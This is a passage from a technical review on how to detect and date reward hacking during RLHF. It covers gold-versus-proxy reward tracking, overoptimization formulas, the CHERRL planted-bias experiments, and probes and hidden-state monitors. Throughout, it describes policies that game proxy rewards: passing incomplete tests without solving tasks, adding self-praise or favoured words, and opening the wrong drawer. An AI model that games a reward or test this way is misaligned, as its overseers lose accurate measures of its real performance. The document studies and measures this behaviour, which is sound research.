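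The evidence for Adversarial Reward Auditing as a general test of robustness is narrower than the evidence for Adv-RM. The experiments cover exploits that researchers already knew how to measure, and the Auditor can miss faults in the preference data because its genuine examples come from the same data. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance), but transfer to or from test gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

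## Running RLHF and tracking true quality

An attack can prove that a reward model has a fault, but only a training run can show whether an ordinary policy would exploit that fault. The tester trains a policy against the reward model, saves copies of it along the way (checkpoints), and scores each checkpoint's answers with a gold reward that the policy never trains on.

### Setting up the run

Before training, the tester sets aside some prompts for evaluation and records how the starting model answers them. Each checkpoint then answers the same prompts, and the tester scores every answer with both the proxy and the gold reward. Every 50 steps, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also logs the KL divergence and how often the proxy and gold rewards agree about which of two answers from the current policy is better. Falling agreement can be an early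 warning, although it may only mean that the answers have become too similar to rank.

A tester has to keep training the policy until its true quality clearly declines, whereas a developer who wants a good policy can stop at the peak. A strong KL penalty can prevent the policy from reaching that decline, so the tester should use a weak penalty or none.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. The same small model graded the stories during training, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 supplied the gold reward. They measured the gold reward every 50 to 100 steps and stopped training when it began to fall, which happened within a few hundred steps. At its best, the policy had achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the stronger model's scores.

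Each check needs enough gold scores to detect a decline. In the household-repair example, the policy's win rate fell from 66% at step 200 to 58% at step 300. With 100 comparisons per checkpoint, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 comparisons, it is about 2 points. Checks this large use many gold scores. In the experiments where Ye and Benton improved the grader by rewriting its prompt, they used most of the gold scores to track hacking and choose between graders.

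### Human raters

People are the most direct source of gold reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic describe it as rigorous to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, and they did this for their final chat models. At every turn of a conversation, the crowdworker chose between replies from two snapshots. The gains measured from these choices were significantly smaller than the reward model had predicted.

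The discrepancy arose partly from hacking and partly because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers judged conversations that the snapshots had helped to write. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, much of the discrepancy disappeared. A tester should therefore give the proxy and the gold reward the same answers to score.

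Human raters miss some flaws too. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken links. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If a policy learned to invent sources, raters like these might score it higher.

### Judge models

A judge model can score thousands of answers quickly, so researchers can test more checkpoints on more prompts. Averaging keeps its random errors manageable. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging over 100 stories reduces that noise to about half a point, which is small compared with the 39-point rise in the average from training on the judge's own scores. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias, and judge models' scores can differ sharply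 from human ratings of adversarial answers.

The form of the question put to the judge also matters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two forms. In one, the judge sees a single answer and decides whether it is a hack, based on a list of signs such as needless refusal or a generic reply. In the other, it scores the policy's answer and the starting model's answer side by side, from 0 to 10. The list lets researchers count known hacks but may miss new kinds. Side-by-side scoring can register any loss of quality, though a fault in a few answers may barely change the average.

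Averages can hide serious faults, no matter who or what supplies the gold reward. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), the overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. Bai and colleagues found that many of their earlier policies answered every remotely sensitive question in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Scoring each type of prompt separately would make such faults easier to see.

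### A second reward model trained on held-out preferences

Bai and colleagues also devised a test that needs no new human judgments. They split their preference data, about 140,000 comparisons, into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies against one reward model and evaluated them with the other, as a researcher would use a test set to check for overfitting. The reward models and policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

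The two reward models agreed closely at first. In the main example, they diverged after the policy had trained on about 150,000 sampled answers, and the model used for training gave the higher scores. The team concluded that RLHF becomes less robust at higher scores and that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones.

A gap between the two scores can appear while quality is still improving. Some of each reward model's errors come from its half of the data. The policy learns to exploit these errors in the model it trains against, but the second model does not share them, so its score rises more slowly. A fall in the second model's score is stronger evidence of hacking.

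The team acknowledged that the two models can also share errors. Both halves of the data would contain the crowdworkers' preference for links, whether or not they worked, so the test could miss a policy that invents links. The experiment also could not show whether policies would learn to pad their answers at length, because it limited answers to 32 tokens.

### A larger reward model that also wrote the labels

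Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the full rise and fall of true quality, but this would have taken too many human judgments. They replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

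With this design, a tester can score as many answers as compute allows, and the gold reward is exactly the preference the proxy was supposed to learn. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats the design with public models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. It adds a version with 25% of the labels flipped, since human annotators disagree about that often, and hacking appeared in that version too.

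The design cannot reveal cases where the gold model doesn't match what people want, and the proxy may share the gold model's errors. Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

The design tests ways of building a reward model, such as using more data or a larger network, while a developer usually wants to know how robust a particular finished model is. If that model learned from human labels, no gold model produced those labels, so the tester still needs people, a judge or an independent reward model to evaluate the policy.

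### What Gao and colleagues found

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. The peak gold reward rose smoothly with their size when the policy and the amount of data were held fixed.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same data four times did not.

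Policy size mattered less than the team expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started better and gained less, but the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both. Because the team tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that the result holds generally.

At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two, the team left the penalty out of its other reinforcement learning runs. In the replication with public models, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated hacking when the labels were noisy, but the final policy was significantly worse than with smaller penalties. The two results are compatible if a large penalty prevents hacking by stopping the policy before it has made most of its gains.

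### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold reward well. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gain in gold reward over the starting model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how much early optimization improves true quality, and β how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so β measures how fragile a proxy is.

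Bai and colleagues explain why d, the square root of the KL divergence, is a natural scale. For a small change in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in proportion to the change. Reward should therefore rise linearly with d, and in their runs the proxy reward roughly did so for much of training.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so

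α − 2βd = 0, which gives d = α/(2β)

The gold reward at that point is α²/(4β). A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward, but that is where the maximum occurs.

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d. The derivative of d log d is log d + 1, so

α − β log d − β = 0, which gives d = exp(α/β − 1)

The height of this peak is β times d. Because β appears in an exponent, a small change in it can move the peak a long way. The table shows the gold reward for two invented reward models, both with α = 0.5.

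| KL divergence | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.90 (peak) | 1.23 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| 106 | 0.35 | 1.55 (peak) |
| 200 | −0.42 | 1.45 |

Reducing β by a quarter moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106. With the same coefficients, the best-of-n peak would move only from about 1.6 to about 2.8.

The example also shows that the peak is hard to locate. For the more fragile reward model, the gold reward stays within 8% of its maximum from a KL divergence of 10 to 40, so measurement noise can easily shift the apparent peak, and the estimated onset depends heavily on the rule used to date it. Fitting the whole curve uses more of the data, but a 5% error in β could still put the peak anywhere from a KL divergence of 16 to 26.

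### How far to trust the formulas

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula holds only for averages over many prompts. For example, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

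The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at the start of training, and the team says it probably does not hold there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. The formula fitted well, but the best-of-n shape, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The two can predict peaks in different places when extrapolated beyond the data, so a tester should continue the run past the peak instead of relying on a formula to predict it.

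Those runs also show why frequent checkpoints matter. With loose limits on KL divergence, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, so a tester who saved only the final policy would have missed the peak.

The start of the curve is more predictable. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula for gentle optimization:

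gain in human-rated quality ≈ A√KL + B × KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve. A is the square root of 2, times the correlation between proxy score and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B, which can also be estimated from rated answers, describes how the curve starts to bend. On one set of summaries, the actual gain at a KL divergence of 0.1 averaged 0.215, and the predicted gain was off by 0.017 on average. The prediction requires no training run, but it covers only the beginning of the curve. Even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19, and a negative B means gains are slowing but doesn't imply they will reverse.

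Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model during training. If developers split a run of total distance d into k equal stages and refit before each one, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. For the more fragile reward model in the table, four stages covering the distance to the original peak would add about 1.2 to a gain of 0.9. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same after every refit, which may be optimistic. When Ye and Benton repeatedly updated their grader's prompt, almost all the improvement came before or just after the first update. Fine-tuning the grader on fresh written feedback worked much better.

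### Steps or KL divergence

Time to hacking can be measured in training steps, which are easy to count and which a developer can use to judge how long a particular run can safely continue. But how much the policy changes per step varies between runs. Doubling the learning rate or sampling more answers per step can make hacking start at an earlier step without any change in the reward model. Gao and colleagues also found that, after the same number of steps, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point than the smaller one. With a KL penalty, the step count keeps rising even after the policy has almost stopped changing.

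KL divergence avoids these problems by measuring how far the policy has moved, but it doesn't show in which direction. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially change behavior. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, a trained policy gained about half as much quality as the ideal policy at the same KL divergence.

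*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that deteriorated while its KL divergence seemed negligible. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. The test was small, but by the end of training accuracy had fallen by 43 points on a separate set of 320 questions. The KL divergence may have seemed negligible partly because of its unit. Many training programs log the average KL divergence per token, and 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 over a 300-token answer.

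KL figures from different papers may also not be comparable, even for the same training method, because the papers may estimate KL divergence differently. The usual estimate is the average log probability ratio, which is noisy and can be negative, although true KL divergence never is. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* instead averages half the square of the log ratio. The two estimates agree when the policy has barely moved, but if every sampled answer had a log ratio of 10, the usual estimate would be 10 and the other would be 50.

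The choice of axis also changes how large the difference between two reward models appears. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table shows peaks at KL divergences of 20 and 106, so the second is more than 5 times the first, but it would take only about 2.3 times as many steps to reach. Both ratios are correct, so a claim that one reward model lasts "five times as long" as another needs to specify whether it refers to steps or KL divergence.

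A tester could also plot gold reward against proxy reward. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on this plot than when plotted against KL divergence. The plot works best for comparing optimization methods on one reward model, since different reward models score on different scales.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one that September. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the attainable gain in gold reward scales as

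√(min(log M, K))

Either the data or the optimization can be the bottleneck. Extra comparisons do not help much when K is small, because the policy cannot move far enough to use them. When K is large, the policy has already used the information in the comparisons, so further optimization gains little.

The proof treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It sets two upper limits on the gain:

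- **From the KL limit.** The starting model picks answers without knowing their rewards, so its average is the mean of the bell curve. A standard inequality shows that a policy within K of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The tightest choice of t gives σ√(2K).
- **From the data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt, the policy has information about roughly 2pM candidates and can do no better than choose the best. The expected maximum of that many draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

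To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, which takes about M comparisons. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer, as far as its KL limit allows. Using √(2M) candidates instead of 2M makes little difference, because the logarithm of a square root is half the original. When labels are noisy, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win is good enough if there are many answers.

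The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. They also tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning that gives high-scoring answers more weight without training a policy.

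For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, these were the fits, where an R² of 1 would be perfect:

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. Over the whole range, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so it is almost a linear function of log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Tests on the two larger proxies with noise-free labels favoured √(log M).

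Every prompt in the experiment contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The rule implies that the useful KL limit should grow slowly, with log(pM). If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit from about 8.7 to 13.3 and the maximum gain by only 24%. If only 1% were relevant, the same increase in data would raise the limit from about 4.1 to 8.7, equivalent to going from about 160 to 16,000 samples in best-of-n. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for predicting how the limit changes with more data than for setting it.

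The numbers do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

The theory also doesn't predict when hacking begins. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, which is the best estimate the data allow. As a policy optimizes that proxy harder, its expected gold reward levels off but never falls. A real reward model is a trained network that can overrate unfamiliar answers, and two networks trained on the same comparisons may do so at different points. The number of comparisons limits how much a policy can gain, but a tester still has to run RLHF to find out when a particular reward model starts to fail.

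## Finding the point at which hacking begins

Time to hacking has no value until the tester chooses a rule for the onset. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Onset | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Gold reward reaches its maximum | Gold reward at frequent checkpoints |
| Break-even | Gold reward falls back to the starting model's level | Gold reward, and a run long enough to get there |
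| Joint threshold | The gap between proxy and gold reward and the share of answers with a visible shortcut both pass set limits | Both rewards on one scale, and a way to recognize the shortcut |
| Majority | At least half of the sampled answers are hacks | A detector that classifies each answer |

In the household-repair run, gold reward peaks at step 200, and step 400 is the first checkpoint at which people prefer the starting model. Suppose padded answers also make up 2%, 16%, 34%, 62% and 88% of the samples at the five checkpoints. The majority rule gives step 300. A joint threshold with a 15% limit on padding gives step 100 if the gap between the rewards has also passed its limit by then, although the answers are still improving at that point.

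Real runs show similar differences. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests and used the complete set as the gold reward. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. They dated the onset of hacking to the first of two consecutive evaluations with at least 25% hacks, near step 164. The share was still about 40% around step 180, so the majority rule would give an even later date.

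Deng and colleagues use the majority rule, and give the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches it.

### From the peak to the break-even point

The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues, R = d(α − β log d), peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The break-even point is where R returns to zero:

α − β log d = 0, which gives d = exp(α/β)

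This is e times the value of d at the peak. KL divergence is d², so the break-even point lies at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak. The coefficients cancel, so the factor is the same for every reward model that follows the curve. These are the results for the two invented reward models from the previous section, both with α = 0.5:

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.15 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
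| KL divergence at the peak | 20 | 106 | 5.3 |
| KL divergence at break-even | 148 | 786 | 5.3 |

The more robust reward model withstands 5.3 times as much KL divergence whether the tester uses the peak or the break-even point.

Measured in steps, the peaks and the break-even points might give different ratios between the two models. Suppose the KL divergence in both runs grows with the square of the number of steps, and the fragile model peaks at step 200 and the sturdier one at step 460. If this growth continued, the models would break even at about steps 544 and 1,252, and the ratio would stay at 2.3. But if a falling learning rate made the KL divergence grow at a constant rate after step 600, the sturdier model would break even at about step 1,604, and the ratio would rise to almost 3. With a KL penalty, the sturdier model's run might never reach a KL divergence of 786, in which case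 it would have no break-even point.

The factor of 7.4 also depends on the formula. For best-of-n, the break-even point is at d = α/β, where d is twice as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large. A quadratic curve fitted some training runs about as well as Gao's logarithmic one, so the factor for a real run is uncertain. If the rule for when hacking begins changes, the ratio between two reward models stays the same only if both follow the same kind of curve.

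The break-even point is easier to locate than the peak because the curve is steeper there. For the fragile model, even with an error of 0.05 in the gold reward, the estimate would fall at a KL divergence between 142 and 155. But the tester has to train for about 2.7 times as many steps, and the result is less useful to a developer, who would want to stop long before the policy had lost everything it had gained.

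### CHERRL: planting a bias and dating its exploitation

Nobody knows beforehand which fault a policy will find in an ordinary reward model, so there is no answer key for the onset. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the fault. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a judge model as the source of reward and adds a bonus for one chosen feature:

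proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score, which serves as the gold reward, is the judge's score for the answer against a written rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has the feature and to 0 otherwise. The team tried four features: particular words, a fixed output format, a tone marked by phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions), with one bias per run, for a total of eight runs.

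At each training step t, they measure two signals:

- **The gap G(t)** is the average of the proxy reward minus the clean score over all sampled answers.
- **The shortcut prevalence M(t)** is the percentage of high-scoring answers (proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. The team ignores steps with fewer than 20 such answers.

They smooth both signals by averaging over five steps, from t − 2 to t + 2. The onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals reach their thresholds. To avoid relying on one arbitrary choice, they use three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 threshold pairs gives a candidate onset. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earlier step. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around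 it.

This procedure is the most fully specified of those discussed here, but both of its signals measure only how often answers use the shortcut. Every bonus is worth 0.5, so G(t) is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, and a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of answers do. The team's definition of reward hacking also requires that the clean score has stopped rising, which neither signal measures.

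Five of the paper's authors audited four runs by labelling the shortcut in each of 120 answers as absent, weak or dominant. The answers were taken in equal numbers from before, around and after the reference onset. The labellers did not see the training step, the reward or one another's labels. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. Only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant" labels.

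The audit shows that people can recognize these shortcuts consistently once they know what to look for, but agreement about individual answers does not show that the reference onset is timed correctly. In a separate check of the clean score, two authors graded answers from 24 evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Six of the eight runs hacked

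| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. The team suspects that these features were so rare in the policy's answers that it would have needed much longer to discover them.

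In five of the six runs, the reference onset is also the earliest candidate, possibly because of the rule for ties. If the gap is always the last signal to reach its threshold, the choice of prevalence threshold doesn't affect the onset. Each of the three gap thresholds then yields its own onset four times, once per prevalence threshold, and the three-way tie goes to the earliest. Readers should therefore treat the reference onset as an early estimate and also look at the interval, especially for the format bias, where it spans 142 steps.

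Whether a final policy counts as having hacked can depend on the rule. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the three VerInstruct policies that hacked scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the starting model's 31.7. On HealthBench, the self-praise policy fell from 42.8 to 36.1, but the policies trained with the other two biases finished at 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the starting model. By the break-even rule, those two policies had not begun to hack, at least on this benchmark. They still did worse than a policy trained without any planted bias, which scored 47.4.

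### Why some biases take longer to exploit

The last column of the table is the team's explanation for the differences in onset. It compares how often the feature appears in good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and in the rest, using only the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in other answers

If self-praise appeared in 10% of good answers and 18% of the others, the odds would be 0.11 and 0.22, and the odds ratio about 0.5. A policy learning to write good answers would then produce self-praise less often, and the bonus would have to overcome that trend. If a feature's ratio is above 1, learning to write good answers makes the feature more common, so the policy soon samples it often enough for the bonus to reinforce it.

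Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With so few runs, a correlation that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The team also varied the size of the bonus in two of the settings. Compared across those settings, the results contradict their claim that a lower odds ratio still went with a later onset at every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), but its onset came earlier, at step 133 instead of 316. The same happens with a bonus of 1.0, and with the main bonus of 0.5 if the odds ratio is measured over the first 30 steps instead of 60. The explanation is plausible, but six runs with one small policy are not enough to settle it, and the odds ratio does not account for how common the feature is to begin with.

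Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. On HealthBench, the word bias took 133 steps to exploit with a bonus of 0.3, 91 with 0.5 and 70 with 1.0. The rule for detecting onset can cause part of such a shift. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the favoured format passed 20% around step 170 regardless of the bonus, but the reported onset moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew. If the gap thresholds were the same for every bonus, reaching the lowest one would require 27% of answers to earn the bonus when it was 0.3, but only 8% when it was 1.0.

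After a policy discovers a bias, how fast it exploits the bias seems to depend on whether it can produce the rewarded feature. When asked directly for each feature, the starting model succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for the format. That fits the slow rise of the format shortcut, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers.

### Dating the onset from training logs

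A developer with an ordinary reward model has no separate clean score. The CHERRL team therefore built an agent that searches the training logs for the point where hacking begins. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files and running code. It gets the step, prompt, answer, proxy reward and rubric for each sample, but not the clean score or the bonus.

The better of its two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, and its estimate fell within the interval in four of the six runs. Most of the error came from the format run, where it placed the onset at step 383 instead of 301, which is still inside that run's wide interval. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which checked three answers at each of 16 fixed checkpoints, raised no alarm in three of the runs.

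In its successful searches, the agent followed a pattern that a human auditor could copy. It compared early and late answers to find a suspicious feature, counted that feature at widely spaced checkpoints, then read more closely where the count rose. In an earlier trial, the agent used a different language model and compared only the first and last checkpoints of a run in which hacking began at step 116. It recognized the hacking but dated it to step 631, the end of the run.

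All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would report hacking in a run that had none. The agent also sometimes found nearly the right starting step but misidentified the shortcut. In the tone run, it put the start at step 75, seven steps late, and described the shortcut as padding with commentary. The agent can only find the starting step in retrospect, because it needs the later answers to know which feature to count in the earlier ones.

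### Probing the policy before it hacks

Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for a warning that comes before the hacks. They suspected that a policy first learns what the proxy fails to check, and exploits that knowledge later. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, and asked three questions about each program:

- Does it solve the task?
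- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass the tests without solving the task?

Two judge models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three replies earned at least 4. The team calls the underlying ability PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title.

The three parts emerged in order. Assessment of correctness passed the team's threshold around step 27, prediction of the test result around step 47, and explanation of the exploit around step 103. The combined probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, 40 steps before hacking began at step 164.

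The probe score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could show. Among checkpoints with under 5% hacks, those with a high probe score averaged 37% hacks twenty steps later, while those with a low score averaged only 5%. The high-scoring group even ended up hacking more than checkpoints that started at 15% to 30% hacks but had a low probe score, which averaged 25% after the same twenty steps.

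Whether the probe gives an early warning depends on the rule used to date the onset of hacking. The gold pass rate peaked near step 100, so by the peak rule the combined score crossed its threshold about 24 steps after the onset. The threshold of 0.35 is also descriptive. The team reports that nearby values give the same order of events, but a different threshold would change the 40-step lead.

The probe measures what the policy can do, which may differ from what it does. At about step 180, the team switched one copy of the policy to the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the probe score stayed around 0.73. After 80 steps on the gold reward, they switched it back to the incomplete tests, and it reached the onset again in 22 steps instead of 164. A high probe score is therefore a reason to watch a policy closely, but it would be a poor measure of the reward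 model, because it stayed high even when there was nothing in the reward to exploit.

Preparing the probe also takes prior knowledge. The team knew the three loopholes in their tests and could assemble programs that used them. Someone testing a learned reward model would first need examples of answers it overrates. An attack on the model could supply these examples.

### Signals in the policy's hidden states

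A policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token, may change before its answers do. Beigi and colleagues found directions in these states that correspond to the three parts of PRIME. Activity along them rose around steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the replies to the questions changed. Removing the directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy, so they seem to contribute to the hacking. But the team located them with data from step 200, when the policy was already hacking, so a tester could use them as an early warning only in a later run, and only if they carry over to it.

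In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the policy's hidden states to delay hacking rather than to find when it begins. They found that in the policy's deeper layers, answers with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's final-layer hidden states into the reward model. After each policy update, it retrains a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

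With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, which suggests that they contribute information. These results are evidence that hidden states reflect quality, but they don't show when hacking begins. Because R2M keeps changing the reward model, a run that uses it also cannot measure how long the original reward model would have lasted before hacking began.

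Other studies train detectors on hidden states. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell their hidden states apart. They tested the classifier on versions trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its F1 score (which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms; 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the reference. The models learned to hack by imitation, so it is unclear from this experiment how early the signal would appear in reinforcement learning.

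"Onset" can also mean a point within a single answer. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), the hidden states of 278 hacked answers moved towards clusters associated with hacking before the first token that annotators had marked as a hack. The text before that token sometimes discussed the exploit, which may explain some of the movement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tracks a similar signal in coding agents and finds that its peaks predict the next hacking edit better than its average does. Such detectors could count the hacks for the majority rule, but they do not measure how many training steps a reward model withstands before hacking begins.

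A signal from the reward model itself may be more relevant for comparing reward models. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the Cluster Separation Index, which flags answers whose internal representations in the reward model are extreme outliers. Over-trained policies tend to produce such answers. An outlier is not necessarily a bad answer, so the tester still needs a gold reward to confirm that hacking has begun.

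### Hacking without a fall in gold reward

The peak and break-even rules assume that hacking eventually lowers the gold reward. *CriticHack* describes robot policies whose hacking did not lower it. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the proxy reward came from Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the robot's attempt. The simulator recorded whether the robot opened the middle drawer, a different drawer or none.

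| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. A tester who used task success as the gold reward would have seen steady improvement under Robometer and reported no onset of hacking. Wrong-drawer failures also rose on a physical robot, from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

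This happens because Robometer gives low scores to most failed attempts, in which the robot achieves little, but scores opening the wrong drawer about as high as success because it looks like progress. Under the penalized objective, each outcome's share grows in proportion to e^(score/β), so success and opening the wrong drawer both become more common, while low-scoring failures become rarer.

Suppose success and the wrong drawer both score 0.6, all other failures score 0.2, and β is 0.5. If the three outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, the optimal policy produces them 27%, 23% and 50% of the time. The same calculation applies to a language model that can replace useless answers with a mixture of good ones and convincing bad ones.

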